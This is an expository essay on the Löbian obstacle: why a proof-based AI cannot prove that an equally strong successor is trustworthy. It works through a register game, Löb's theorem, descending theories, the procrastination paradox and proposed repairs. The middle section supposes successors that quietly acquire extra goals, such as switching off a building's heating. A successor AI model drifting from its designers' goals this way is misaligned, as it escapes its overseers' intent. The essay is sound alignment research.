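Suppose the agent is slow and has not yet solved the puzzle. It considers handing the registers over to a faster successor that also reasons in PA and follows the same rule. The rule applies to handing over too, so the agent must first prove "if I hand over, then G".

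The AI can read its successor's code and verify that the successor's checker accepts a list of formulas only if each one is an axiom of PA or follows from earlier ones by the rules. It can also verify that the program cannot reach the write command without passing through the checker, and that the successor leaves the registers empty if it finds no proof. It can see which goal the successor uses. These are all facts about a finite program, and PA can in principle prove them.

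The predecessor can then reason as follows, for any numbers x and y:

1. Suppose the successor writes x and y.
2. Its code allows this only after its checker has passed a PA proof of "if the successor writes x and y, then G". So PA proves that statement.
3. Therefore that statement is true.
4. Lines 1 and 3 together give G.

If the successor never writes anything, the score stays at 0 and G still holds. So the predecessor has the proof it needs, if it is justified in using line 3.

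Line 3 infers "it is true" from "the successor proved it". This is an instance of the soundness schema, □X → X, so it depends on PA being right, whereas lines 1 and 2 concern only what a program does. The predecessor can't check the successor's proof, because the successor hasn't found one yet. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □X → X only if it already proves X.

Suppose the successor writes a bad pair, such as 3 and 5. Then PA proves "if the successor writes 3 and 5, then G". From the rules of the game, PA also proves "if the successor writes 3 and 5, then not G". And PA proves that the successor does write 3 and 5, because it can verify a program's finite computation step by step. These three theorems contradict one another, so if PA is consistent, the successor will never write 3 and 5. The predecessor can follow this whole argument inside PA except for the assumption that PA is consistent,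 which PA cannot prove unless it is inconsistent.

Consistency is enough in this game because a finite calculation would reveal any bad result. It would not be enough with other goals, such as finishing a job eventually. A successor with a consistent but unsound theory might "prove" that a search will end and then wait forever for it.

### What the predecessor has to be able to trust

In this game the predecessor could run the successor, watch it write 2 and 6, and check that pair, but then it would have solved the puzzle itself. The *Vingean principle* requires the predecessor to approve the successor without such a prediction. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, applies this to the proof by allowing the successor's actions to appear only inside phrases such as "for every x and y". The four-line argument meets this requirement, since 2 and 6 do not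 appear in it.

The same difficulty arises when an agent keeps thinking without modifying itself. In Arbital's example, a chess player that can reason about itself would not spend another minute on a move if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing. It needs some reason to expect otherwise, but it can't know in advance what those thoughts will be.

As Fallenstein and Soares argue, the usual theory of rational choice violates the Vingean principle. In that theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The standard version also assumes *logical omniscience*, the idealisation that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent has read its successor's code and knows what the successor will observe, it already knows everything the successor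 will do.

An agent should also be able to trust its own code. Suppose that on Monday it proves a theorem X, then keeps the theorem but deletes the enormous proof to save space. On Tuesday it reads in its log that its checker accepted a PA proof of X. If the agent believes the log, it knows □X, but it can't infer X from □X without the same step as in line 3. An agent without that step would have to prove X again every time it wanted to use it.

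In practice, an engineer would program the agent to treat stored theorems as established, as existing proof software does. This would be good engineering, but the agent would have no reason of its own to follow the instruction. If it later considered a rewrite that removed the instruction, or extended it to theorems from an unreliable checker, it could not identify what was wrong with the change.

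The agent should trust any outside prover that runs the same theory as much as it trusts itself, allowing for the chance that either machine is broken. For example, suppose the same checker runs on a second machine, which the agent has inspected as thoroughly as its own hardware. The second machine reports that it has found a PA proof of Goldbach's conjecture, but the proof is too long to send. If the agent would accept this result from its own log but rejects the report, it is treating the location of a computation as evidence about mathematics.

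The ability to approve successors must also never run out. One way to justify line 3 is to give the predecessor a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can trust proofs in T₉₉, so it can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈, and so on. After a hundred rewrites, the agent reasons in plain PA and cannot approve a successor that also uses PA. Starting with a stronger theory in the sequence would only delay this.

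An agent *tiles* if it approves successors that make decisions the same way it does, and they in turn do the same, without end. The name comes from identical tiles covering a floor. The agent with a hundred layers doesn't tile, and neither does an agent that approves only simple tools, such as a program that writes 2 and 6 and then stops. Demski uses "tiling" more broadly, for any property that agents maintain over time, and studies it in agents that maximize expected utility.

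A bad agent can still tile. An agent that installs every program it comes across tiles trivially, because it approves successors as reckless as itself. An agent whose goal is to write 3 and 5 might also tile very well and lose 1,000 points every time. Tiling matters because an agent with a good goal and good reasoning can lose both if its way of deciding does not carry over to its successors.

### How extra goals creep in

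The proof-based agent's rule protects G but allows successors to have other goals too. Suppose a successor acts only when it has proved both G and a further statement H. If line 3 is available, the predecessor can approve this successor, because whatever the successor does will make both G and H true, and therefore G.

In the register game, let H be "the first number is larger than the second". The successor writes 6 and 2 instead of 2 and 6 and scores the same 20 points. Then it builds its own successor, which also requires both numbers to be odd. Two odd numbers never multiply to 12, so this agent finds no pair it may write, leaves the registers empty, scores 0 and can never earn the 20 points. The original goal still holds, since the score hasn't fallen below zero, and both approvals were correct under the rule.

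An extra goal can also lead to new actions. Suppose the agent controls its building's heating as well as the registers. The rule has always allowed it to switch the heating off, because doing so has no effect on the score, but the original agent had no reason to. A successor with the added goal of keeping the building cold does have a reason, and the predecessor can still prove that the score is safe.

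These problems arise because the rule accepts any action that is good enough by the standard of G, even when a better one is available. Economists call this satisficing. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* lists the weakness of satisficing among the difficulties it leaves open. A designer could write a more complete goal that mentions the 20 points, the heating and much else, but it would not constrain later versions on anything she forgot to mention.

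She could also require the successor's goal to match the old one symbol for symbol. This would exclude H, but also harmless changes, such as rewriting "the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12" as "one number is 2 and the other is 6", which means the same and is quicker to check. To allow such changes, the agent would have to judge whether two descriptions of a goal are equivalent and trust the reasoning behind that judgement.

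### Freezing the goal

A reader of the 2013 announcement proposed hard-wiring the goal, storing it in memory that no rewrite can alter. His design has three parts: a thinking algorithm, a decision algorithm that includes the top-level goal, and a database of beliefs. Only the beliefs can change. He wrote that if the AI came to believe it should overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi, nothing bad would happen, because it would be unable to do so.

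He also noticed the main weakness, which is that a goal has meaning only in the context of certain beliefs, and those beliefs can change. In the register game, suppose the frozen text of the goal is "registers A and B must never hold a losing pair". A later rewrite reorganises the memory, and the names A and B now refer to a backup copy. To follow the goal, the agent puts 2 and 6 in the backup, while the real registers receive 3 and 5. The agent loses 1,000 points even though the text of the goal is unchanged.

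To prevent this, the designer would also have to freeze the code that interprets the names. In an agent that acts in the wider world, that code includes whatever recognizes people, objects and harm, and these abilities are among those the agent most needs to improve. The reader saw a similar drawback in his own design, since a thinking algorithm that can't change can't learn to handle new types of belief. A frozen goal also constrains only the agent that contains it, and doesn't determine which goal that agent puts into another machine.

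### A separate rule for internal changes

Another way out is to leave the agent's rule for ordinary actions alone and add a special rule for changes to itself. For the register game it could say:

install any successor whose code acts only on PA proofs of G

This rule removes line 3. The agent reads the successor's code, sees that it satisfies the description and installs it, without proving that the successor will achieve G. The successor can have the same rule, so the pattern continues indefinitely. If PA is sound, the whole chain is safe. A designer who trusts PA might reasonably build this agent.

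The agent has no way to justify the rule, because it can't prove that a successor of this kind achieves G. If it could, it would not need a special rule. This causes no trouble while the rule stays fixed, but a full self-rewrite can change the rule too. Suppose somebody suggests replacing PA in the rule with a slightly stronger theory that lets the agent find proofs faster. The agent can reject the suggestion because the new theory isn't PA, or accept it on some other fixed criterion. It can't work out whether the new theory is as trustworthy as PA, because it never had a reason for trusting PA.

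A special rule for self-modification also needs a boundary between the agent and the outside world. Suppose the agent changes memory it keeps on a rented server, or uses a robot arm to solder a new chip onto itself. In both cases it changes itself by acting on the outside world, so either rule could apply. The two rules can also lead the agent to treat identical programs differently. It would install a faster successor in its own memory but refuse to switch on an identical one in the next room, even though the effect on the registers would be the same, because switching it on counts as an ordinary action and needs a proof that the agent cannot find.

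Under the *naturalistic principle*, an agent judges changes to itself by the same rule as any other action. Its program is a physical pattern in a machine, and rewriting that program has consequences just as moving a chair does, though larger ones. Someone who rejects the principle has to say where the agent ends and why the standard of evidence should change there.

### Why three requirements are needed to produce the obstacle

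The logical obstacle appears only when an agent must satisfy the Vingean principle, tiling and the naturalistic principle together. If it may give up any one of them, it can get past line 3 or avoid it:

| Requirement given up | How the agent deals with line 3 | What this costs |
|---|---|---|
| Vingean principle | It waits for each of the successor's proofs and checks the file itself. | The successor can never act faster than its predecessor can check. |
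| Tiling | It reasons in a stronger theory, which includes the soundness schema for the successor's theory. | Each successor has a weaker theory than the last, and after finitely many rewrites the process stops. |
| Naturalistic principle | It uses a special rule for installing successors, which does not require line 3. | The agent has no grounds for keeping or changing the special rule. |

Checking each file might work for an agent that makes one important decision a month, but it would not work for one whose successor produces a million proofs an hour, some of them too long for the predecessor to store.

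An agent that keeps all three requirements can't wait for the proofs, restrict itself to weaker successors, or exempt its own rewriting from its ordinary standard. It has to use its own theory to prove line 3 in general for a successor that uses the same theory.

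## Why a reasoner cannot certify an equal successor, and what blind trust leads to

In the register game, the predecessor's argument for handing over depends on line 3, the *trust step*, which goes from "the successor has proved this" to "this is true". A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 blocks this step. Its proof is a rigorous version of a fallacious argument for the existence of Santa Claus.

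### The Santa Claus argument

Consider this sentence:

If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists.

Suppose the sentence is true. Then if it is true, Santa Claus exists, because that is its content. We supposed it is true, so Santa Claus exists. This conclusion depends on the supposition, so we have shown only that *if* the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that conditional is the sentence itself. So the sentence is true without any supposition, and Santa Claus exists.

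The same argument would establish the existence of unicorns, so it must contain a mistake. The usual diagnosis blames the word "true", which causes trouble when a sentence applies it to itself. PA avoids this trouble because, as Alfred Tarski showed, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. But PA does have a formula for "provable", so we can try the argument again with a different sentence. Let X be any statement of arithmetic, in place of "Santa Claus exists", and let L be:

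If L is provable, then X.

A formula can't contain its own code number written out in full, because the code number of a formula is always larger than any number written in it. It can, however, contain instructions for calculating that number, just as a computer program can print its own source code without storing a complete copy. Using this technique, logicians can construct, for any X, a sentence L for which PA proves

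L ↔ (□L → X)

where the double arrow means that each side implies the other.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses three properties of provability:

- **Necessitation:** if PA proves A, then PA also proves □A. A proof of A is a finite file, and PA can verify the file by calculation.
- **Distribution:** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, we can join them and add B as the last line.
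- **Internal necessitation:** PA proves □A → □□A. PA can itself carry out the reasoning behind necessitation.

Necessitation applies only to statements that PA has proved. It does not yield A → □A, which is false whenever A is true but unprovable.

Now assume that PA proves □X → X for some particular X. PA then proves every line of this table:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a | L → (□L → X) | one half of the equivalence for L |
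| b | □(L → (□L → X)) | necessitation, from a |
| c | □L → □(□L → X) | distribution, from b |
| d | □L → (□□L → □X) | distribution again, from c |
| e | □L → □□L | internal necessitation |
| f | □L → □X | from d and e |
| g | □X → X | the assumption |
| h | □L → X | from f and g |
| i | L | the other half of the equivalence, from h |
| j | □L | necessitation, from i |
| k | X | from h and j |

So if PA proves □X → X, it proves X. This is *Löb's theorem*. The proof uses no other facts about PA, so it also works for any theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Adding axioms to PA therefore does not avoid the theorem.

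In the Santa Claus argument, supposing that the sentence is true leads directly to the conclusion that Santa Claus exists. In the formal proof, supposing that L is provable leads only to line f, which gives a proof of X. Line g, the trust step, then goes from "X is provable" to X, and the rest of the proof follows the Santa Claus argument. Without line g, the proof stops at line f, which is why PA does not prove that Santa Claus exists.

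Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where X is ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ then means that PA is consistent, so if PA proved it, PA would also prove ⊥ and be inconsistent.

Löb was answering another logician, Leon Henkin, who had asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. By the definition of H, PA proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H.

### What the agent cannot infer

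Let X be "if the successor writes 3 and 5, then G", where G is the goal that the score does not fall below zero. To use the trust step for this pair, the predecessor must prove □X → X. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only if it can prove X. Since 3 and 5 is a losing pair, X amounts to "the successor does not write 3 and 5". So the predecessor can rely on the successor's judgement about 3 and 5 only if it can show, without relying on that judgement, that the successor will never write that pair.

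The same is true of every other losing pair. The predecessor could rule them all out by predicting what the successor will write, but the Vingean principle excludes such predictions. The predecessor can therefore use the trust step only in cases where it doesn't need it.

The same problem arises even if the successor is an exact copy. The predecessor can compare the two programs byte by byte and prove that they accept the same proofs. This shows that the copy is as reliable as the original, but the predecessor has no proof that the original is reliable.

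The same limit applies when an agent uses its own stored theorems or reports from other provers. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a further case. A machine finds a short proof that a proof of A exists, along with a procedure for writing it out, but the proof of A is too long to write. The machine has then shown that it could in principle prove A, but it cannot act on A.

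A programmer could let the machine act on a proof that A is provable (□A) wherever it may act on a proof of A. Weaver shows that this rule misses some cases. For example, the machine may prove "A, or A is provable" without having a proof of either half, and the rule lets it act only if it has one.

A designer who believes that PA is sound cannot simply build general self-trust into the agent's theory. If she wrote a theory T that included PA and the soundness schema for T itself, T would prove □X → X for every X, and so by Löb's theorem it would prove every X. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent with a safe default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. If the agent reasons in a theory like T, such a proof exists for every possible action, so the default appears to be the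 worst option. In the register game, the agent could prove that 3 and 5 are safe, write them and lose 1,000 points.

### A chain of successors from three layers of trust down to PA

Suppose the predecessor reasons in a theory T and its successor in a different theory T′ that includes all of T's axioms, and suppose T can prove this inclusion. Then T proves that T′ proves everything T proves. If T also proved that whatever T′ proves is true, T would prove that whatever T proves is true, and by Löb's theorem T would be inconsistent.

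So the predecessor cannot approve a successor whose theory it can see is as strong as its own. Because of this *Löbian obstacle*, an agent that acts only on proofs seems able to approve only successors with weaker mathematics. Demski (2025) still regards it as a significant obstacle for agents that reason logically. Some attempted repairs depend on the theories being unable to prove how they are related. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) weakens what each theory must prove about the next.

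The direct method is to add layers of trust to PA, as in the earlier example with a hundred layers. With three, the chain runs as follows:

| Agent | Its theory | Strongest theory in the stack that it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| first | T₃, which is T₂ plus "whatever T₂ proves is true" | T₂ |
| second | T₂, which is T₁ plus "whatever T₁ proves is true" | T₁ |
| third | T₁, which is PA plus "whatever PA proves is true" | PA |
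| fourth | PA | none |

The fourth agent can still approve some successors. PA contains infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property a formula can express, and it can prove the soundness of any theory that uses only finitely many of its axioms. So the fourth agent can hand over to a successor with one of these weaker theories, and the theories continue to weaken below PA.

Fallenstein and Soares give a similar example, in which an agent starts seven layers above ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and has no layers left after seven rewrites. In their model, leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor. An agent cannot use this argument to justify even that choice, because its next version would have the same theory.

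A designer could answer the objection that the chain ends by starting with more layers than any machine will use before the end of the universe. But an agent in the chain could never improve its mathematics, because it could not approve a successor that used a stronger axiom, even if it found good reasons to adopt one. The designer would also have to trust the top layer for reasons the agent does not have.

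### What one step down costs

Losing a layer affects peculiar statements such as "PA is consistent", but also an ordinary question about whole numbers that the English mathematician Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944.

To start a Goodstein sequence, take a number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. For example, 4 is 2². Then change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. This gives 3³ − 1, or 26. Write 26 using powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue. The sequence that starts at 4 begins like this:

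| Base | Number | Number written in that base |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 222 |
| 4 | 41 | 221 |
| 5 | 60 | 220 |
| 6 | 83 | 215 |
| 7 | 109 | 214 |

The numbers grow for an extremely long time, but the sequence eventually reaches 0, and the right-hand column shows why. After the first step, the exponents are smaller than the base and no longer change, so each step keeps the same digits, reads them in the next base and subtracts 1. The last digit counts down to 0. Then the middle digit drops by one and the last digit starts again from a larger value, as it does between 220 and 215. The middle digit can drop only finitely many times before the first digit has to drop, and the first digit can drop only twice, so the sequence must end. The number of steps it takes has about 121 million digits.

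With larger starting numbers, the exponents can have exponents of their own, so the countdown has more levels. Goodstein proved that every sequence ends. PA can also prove this for any particular starting number, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove that all the sequences end. The proofs for individual numbers need more and more complicated uses of induction as the numbers grow.

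One layer of trust fills the gap. PA can describe how to construct the proof for each starting number, so it proves "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n ends". An agent with theory T₁ trusts PA's proofs, so it can conclude that for every n, the sequence from n ends. (For this, the layer must cover statements about a variable number n, as the trust step in the register game covered every x and y.)

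Suppose such an agent must never start a routine that might run forever, and it is considering one that takes any starting number and runs until the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. The agent can approve this routine once, for all inputs. If it hands over to a successor that reasons in PA, the successor loses that general conclusion, which is true and useful. It can approve the routine only for one starting number at a time, or for limited groups of them, and needs new proofs as the numbers grow.

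Infinitely many layers would not prevent the decline. Let T_ω be the theory that contains the trust axioms of T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. An agent that reasons in T_ω can approve a successor that reasons in any Tₙ, but by Löb's theorem it cannot approve one that reasons in T_ω. It therefore has to choose a particular n, and if it chooses a million, the chain has a million handovers left.

The designer could add five more layers on top of T_ω, or a second infinite stack. An agent that reaches the bottom of the second stack has to drop into the first, where it can again choose as large an n as it likes, just as the last digit starts again from a larger value when the middle digit drops. But it can make such a fresh choice only finitely many times, so every chain of successors ends, however many layers or stacks the designer adds.

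### Accepting each statement but not all of them

An agent that reasons in PA can prove that, for every starting number, it has a proof that the Goodstein sequence reaches zero. Yet it cannot accept the general statement that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero. Weaver raised a puzzle about such reasoners in an earlier paper, *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*.

Suppose a rational person holds some view of the foundations of mathematics, and a logician claims to have listed exactly the statements that person would accept. If the logician can show that the person would accept every statement on the list, the person should be able to see this too. The person could then accept that the whole list is consistent, which is a further statement, so the list was incomplete. To defend the list, the logician has to claim that the person can see that he would accept each statement but cannot go on to accept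 them all. Weaver found it hard to imagine plausible beliefs that would prevent this step. He was arguing against a widely held view that predicativism, a cautious school of mathematics, can reach every point below a certain infinite ordering called Γ₀ but not Γ₀ itself.

In his 2013 paper, Weaver proves that every consistent theory of the kind discussed here has this gap. Call the theory S, and let A(g) be the statement "g is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". Reasoning inside S, take any number g:

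1. If g is not the code of such a proof, a finite calculation shows this, so S proves A(g).
2. If g is the code of such a proof, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g).
3. So for every g, S proves A(g).

S can prove line 3. If it could always infer "all cases are true" from "each case is provable", it would conclude that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, and so prove its own consistency. This is impossible if S is consistent. A faster computer would not help, because the general statement has no proof in S of any length.

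### Whether people face the same limit

If a person's mathematical reasoning follows some consistent theory of this kind, even one she could never write down, then Löb's theorem applies to her as well, and she cannot prove that everything she will ever prove is true. People still plan ahead and rely on what they worked out yesterday. On this argument, an AI could also function without a general proof that its reasoning is sound.

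The theorem applies to the usual formal models of reasoners. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once agents can form self-referring sentences like L. In a logic of knowledge, "if the agent knows X, then X" is an axiom, and "knows" also has the three properties of provability used above, so the agent ends up knowing everything. A logic of belief does not assume that the agent's beliefs are true, but it typically includes the axiom that she never believes a contradiction. Gödel's argument, with "believes" in place of "proves", derives a contradiction from that axiom.

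One reply is that nobody has shown that human reasoning follows a fixed, consistent theory. People change their minds, hold beliefs with varying degrees of confidence and sometimes accept new axioms without proof. Someone who works in PA and reflects on it will usually come to believe that PA is sound. She has not proved her own theory sound, because accepting this belief moves her from PA to T₁. If she then reflects on T₁, she may move to T₂. So people seem able to move up the sequence of theories, while proof-based agents can only move down it. Each step up is reasonable because of a judgement that the previous theory does not supply, and nobody knows how to program that judgement.

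*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle and are meant to remain defensible models of human knowledge and belief. Even if one of them describes people correctly, that would give limited reassurance about a full self-rewrite, because people rely on their own reasoning from day to day but have never replaced all of it.

### The procrastination paradox

A designer who finds proof-based agents too cautious might build one that accepts whatever its successors prove. Fallenstein and Soares show how such an agent could put off its task forever.

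The agent's goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. Each day the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it starts the next day with the same code and in the same situation. It presses the button unless it has proved that a later version of itself will.

On Monday the agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I do nothing today. Tomorrow's version will have the same code as me.
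2. By that code, tomorrow's version will either press the button or leave it alone.
3. If it presses the button, the goal is met.
4. If it leaves the button alone, it will have proved that a still later version presses it. Whatever it proves is true, so the goal is met in this case too.
5. Either way, a later version presses the button, so I can leave it alone today.

On Tuesday the agent has the same code and evidence, so it reaches the same conclusion. The same happens on Wednesday and every later day, so no version ever presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*, which Fallenstein and Soares compare to a person who always plans to do something later.

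The mistake is in step 4. Monday's agent relies on a proof that Tuesday's agent will find, which relies on Wednesday's proof, and so on. This chain never ends because there is no deadline. If the button had to be pressed by Friday, Friday's agent could not rely on Saturday's and would press it. Thursday's agent could then correctly leave the button to Friday's.

The paradox needs only enough trust in the next version, not a single theory that all the versions use and that trusts itself, which Löb's theorem already makes inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares point out that variants of the argument have caused trouble for two separate attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, one of which used probabilities in place of proofs. A chain of theories that each trust the next can be consistent and still lead to the same failure. The agent's belief that a later version will press the button is false,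 but no finite number of days without a press contradicts it, so the agent never encounters evidence of its mistake.

No real machine has infinitely many days, and a designer can set a deadline or make later presses worth less, so that a promise to press eventually is no longer good enough. These are sensible precautions for a particular task, but they change the goal, and the agent's way of reasoning can still prove false statements. If a goal has no deadline, such as finishing a calculation however long it takes, the fault could return.

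An agent that reasons in plain ZFC does press the button. It cannot prove that its successor's theorems are true, so it cannot take step 4 and falls back on its default of pressing it. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the reason the procrastination paradox does not arise in ZFC, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The trust step would give the right answer in the register game, where the successor's proof rests on a calculation with the numbers it is about to write. It gives the wrong answer in the button game, where each version's proof rests on the next version's proof and no version presses the button. A satisfactory account has to allow the agent to hand over the registers and still make it press the button.

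## Repairs within logic, and what each gives up

The layers of trust above PA run out because there is a lowest layer, so an agent would never run out of layers if they descended forever.

### A series of theories with no last member

Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be theories such that each Dₙ consists of PA and the soundness schema for the next theory, Dₙ₊₁. An agent that reasons in D₀ trusts proofs in D₁, so it can approve a successor that reasons in D₁, which can approve one that reasons in D₂. Each rewrite raises the index by 1, and the series has no last theory. No theory in the series includes its own soundness schema, so Löb's theorem does not apply directly.

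The definition looks circular because D₀ refers to D₁, which refers to D₂, and so on, with no last theory to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports that Will Sawin and Fallenstein proved at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 that the definition makes sense, because exactly one sequence of theories fits it.

Unfortunately, every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. Let Q be the statement "at least one theory in the series is consistent".

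1. Suppose Q is true, and let Dₙ be a consistent theory in the series.
2. Dₙ trusts Dₙ₊₁, so it proves that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent. It therefore proves Q.
3. Dₙ also contains PA. If PA and Q together led to a contradiction, Dₙ would contain that contradiction too, but Dₙ is consistent. So PA + Q is consistent.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself. So the theory PA + Q proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, PA + Q is inconsistent. In other words, PA refutes Q, and no theory in the series is consistent.

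An agent that reasoned in D₀ could therefore prove that any action is safe.

### Herreshoff's guard

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to make the series consistent by attaching a condition to each act of trust. Call the new theories E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on. Each Eₙ consists of PA and the following axiom for every X:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then (if Eₙ₊₁ proves X, then X)

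Mathematicians generally believe that ZFC, the standard set theory, is consistent. If they are right, the condition holds for every n, and PA can confirm this for any particular n by decoding n and checking. So an agent using E₀ can trust a successor using E₁, which can trust one using E₂, and so on for any number of handovers. Every theory in the series also remains stronger than plain PA. Each contains every finite stack of trust layers, so each proves, for example, that all Goodstein sequences end.

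The guard restores consistency because it would stop the series if ZFC were inconsistent. Suppose that some number, say 1,000, coded a contradiction in ZFC. The trust axioms of E₁₀₀₀ would then begin with a false condition and add nothing, so E₁₀₀₀ would be no stronger than PA. E₉₉₉ would have at most one layer of trust above PA, E₉₉₈ at most two, and E₀ at most a thousand. A finite stack of this kind is consistent, and ZFC can prove this. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then E₀ is consistent".

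Suppose E₀ contained a contradiction. The proof of that contradiction could be checked in ZFC, so ZFC would prove that E₀ is inconsistent. By the statement just proved, ZFC would then also prove its own consistency. A theory like ZFC can do that only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, E₀ is too, and the same argument covers the rest of the series.

But an agent that reasons in E₀ will conclude that ZFC is inconsistent. Let C be the statement "ZFC is consistent", and add C as an axiom to every theory in the guarded series. The guard then always passes, so Eₙ + C trusts Eₙ₊₁ without conditions. Given that trust, if Eₙ₊₁ refuted C, C would be false, which contradicts the axiom. So Eₙ + C proves that Eₙ₊₁ does not refute C, which means that Eₙ₊₁ + C is consistent. Each theory in the new series therefore proves the next one consistent, and by the five steps above, every theory in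 it is inconsistent. Since adding C to Eₙ produces a contradiction, each Eₙ, including E₀, proves that C is false.

The agent can check that 0 does not code a contradiction in ZFC, that 1 does not, and so on for any number it tries, yet it still believes that some number does. Suppose its goal is to finish a job, and it can either do the job now or set it to start when a search finds a contradiction in ZFC. It can prove that both plans work, but the search would never end, so under the second plan the job would never start.

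This error is harmless in the register game, where consistency is enough to protect the score. But the guarded agent cannot reliably achieve a goal that requires something to happen eventually.

A better-designed guard would not help, because the procrastination paradox arises in any endless series of theories in which each one fully trusts the next. If the agent that controls the button on day n uses the nth theory, it can follow the paradox's steps to prove that a later agent will press the button. So no agent presses it, and every theory in the series has proved something false.

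Fallenstein describes the guarded theories as consistent but unsound. He and Paul Christiano also found a weaker kind of series in which every theory is sound. Each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, not that its theorems are true. One such series keeps Herreshoff's guard and replaces the rest of the axiom with "Eₙ₊₁ is consistent". The five-step argument no longer works, because PA cannot prove that every theory in the series proves the next one consistent. PA would first have to prove that every guard passes, which amounts to proving that ZFC is consistent.

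In the register game, this series gives an agent a sound way to keep the score from falling through any number of rewrites. It doesn't help with goals like eventually finishing a job, and there seems to be little room to improve it. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) states the limit for 2-consistency, a condition stricter than consistency but weaker than soundness. No program can list an infinite series of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. This limit applies to an AI's successors, since some program has to produce them.

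### Fallenstein's parameter κ

Fallenstein's other approach, which appears in the 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, uses a single theory for all the agents. It adds a new symbol, κ, to the language of PA. This symbol stands for a whole number, but no axiom gives its value. Call the theory K. If X(κ) is a statement that may mention κ, then K has the axiom:

if κ > 0 and K proves X(κ), then X(κ − 1)

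For example, if K proves "the registers are safe until tick 11 + κ", an agent can conclude that they are safe until tick 11 + (κ − 1), provided κ is greater than 0. The agent loses one tick because it relies on the existence of a proof without checking the proof.

The agent's rule allows for this loss. At tick t, it may take an action only if K proves that, after the action, the goal is safe until tick t + κ. Suppose that a parent builds a successor at tick 10 and the successor starts acting at tick 11. With κ = 3, the numbers are as follows:

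| | In general | If κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety the parent needs in order to build at tick 10 | until 10 + κ | until 13 |
| Safety the successor proves before it acts at tick 11 | until 11 + κ | until 14 |
| Safety the parent may infer from the successor's proof | until 11 + (κ − 1) | until 13 |

The parent gets exactly what it needs. To build a third agent, the successor needs safety until tick 14. The third agent, acting from tick 12, proves safety until tick 15, and the successor may trust this proof until tick 14. The pattern continues without end, with each agent using the same theory and the same rule.

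The parent must also cover the case where κ is 0, in which the axiom lets it infer nothing. In that case its rule requires safety only until tick 10, so it checks that the act of building does no immediate damage. It has now proved what it needs for every possible value of κ.

K escapes Löb's theorem because it never proves □X → X outright. For a statement X that doesn't mention κ, it proves only "if κ > 0, then □X → X". If K could prove κ > 0, it could drop the condition, apply the result to ⊥ and prove its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent. For the same reason, a designer cannot add "κ = 3" to the axioms of K. The 3 in the table is a value we choose from outside K to illustrate the bookkeeping.

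We can also show from outside K that every theorem of K is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the trust axioms add nothing, so the theorems are as reliable as those of PA. If every theorem is true when κ is 0, then the trust axioms are true when κ is 1, and therefore so are the theorems. The same step takes us from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on. An agent that has proved safety until tick 10 + κ is therefore safe until tick 11, tick 1,000,010 and any other tick we name.

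The agent cannot reach this conclusion itself. K proves the statement "if κ > 0, then K is consistent". We know that this statement is true when κ is 1, so we conclude that K is consistent. If the agent could also treat κ as an arbitrary number, it would prove its own theory consistent, and the theory would therefore be inconsistent. So the agent can prove that it is safe for κ ticks, but not that κ is greater than 0 or that it will always be safe.

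The rule has two practical limits. First, each handover must take at least one tick. If the parent handed over instantly at tick 10, its successor would prove safety only until 10 + κ, and the parent, which loses a tick by relying on that proof, would fall one tick short of what it needs. Second, the rule suits only goals that the agent can express as staying safe up to some time. If the goal is to press a button eventually, with no deadline, the agent cannot rely on the next version's proof, because it cannot handle the case κ = 0. It therefore presses the button itself, which is correct, but it also cannot delegate a job without a deadline to an equal by relying on that equal's proofs.

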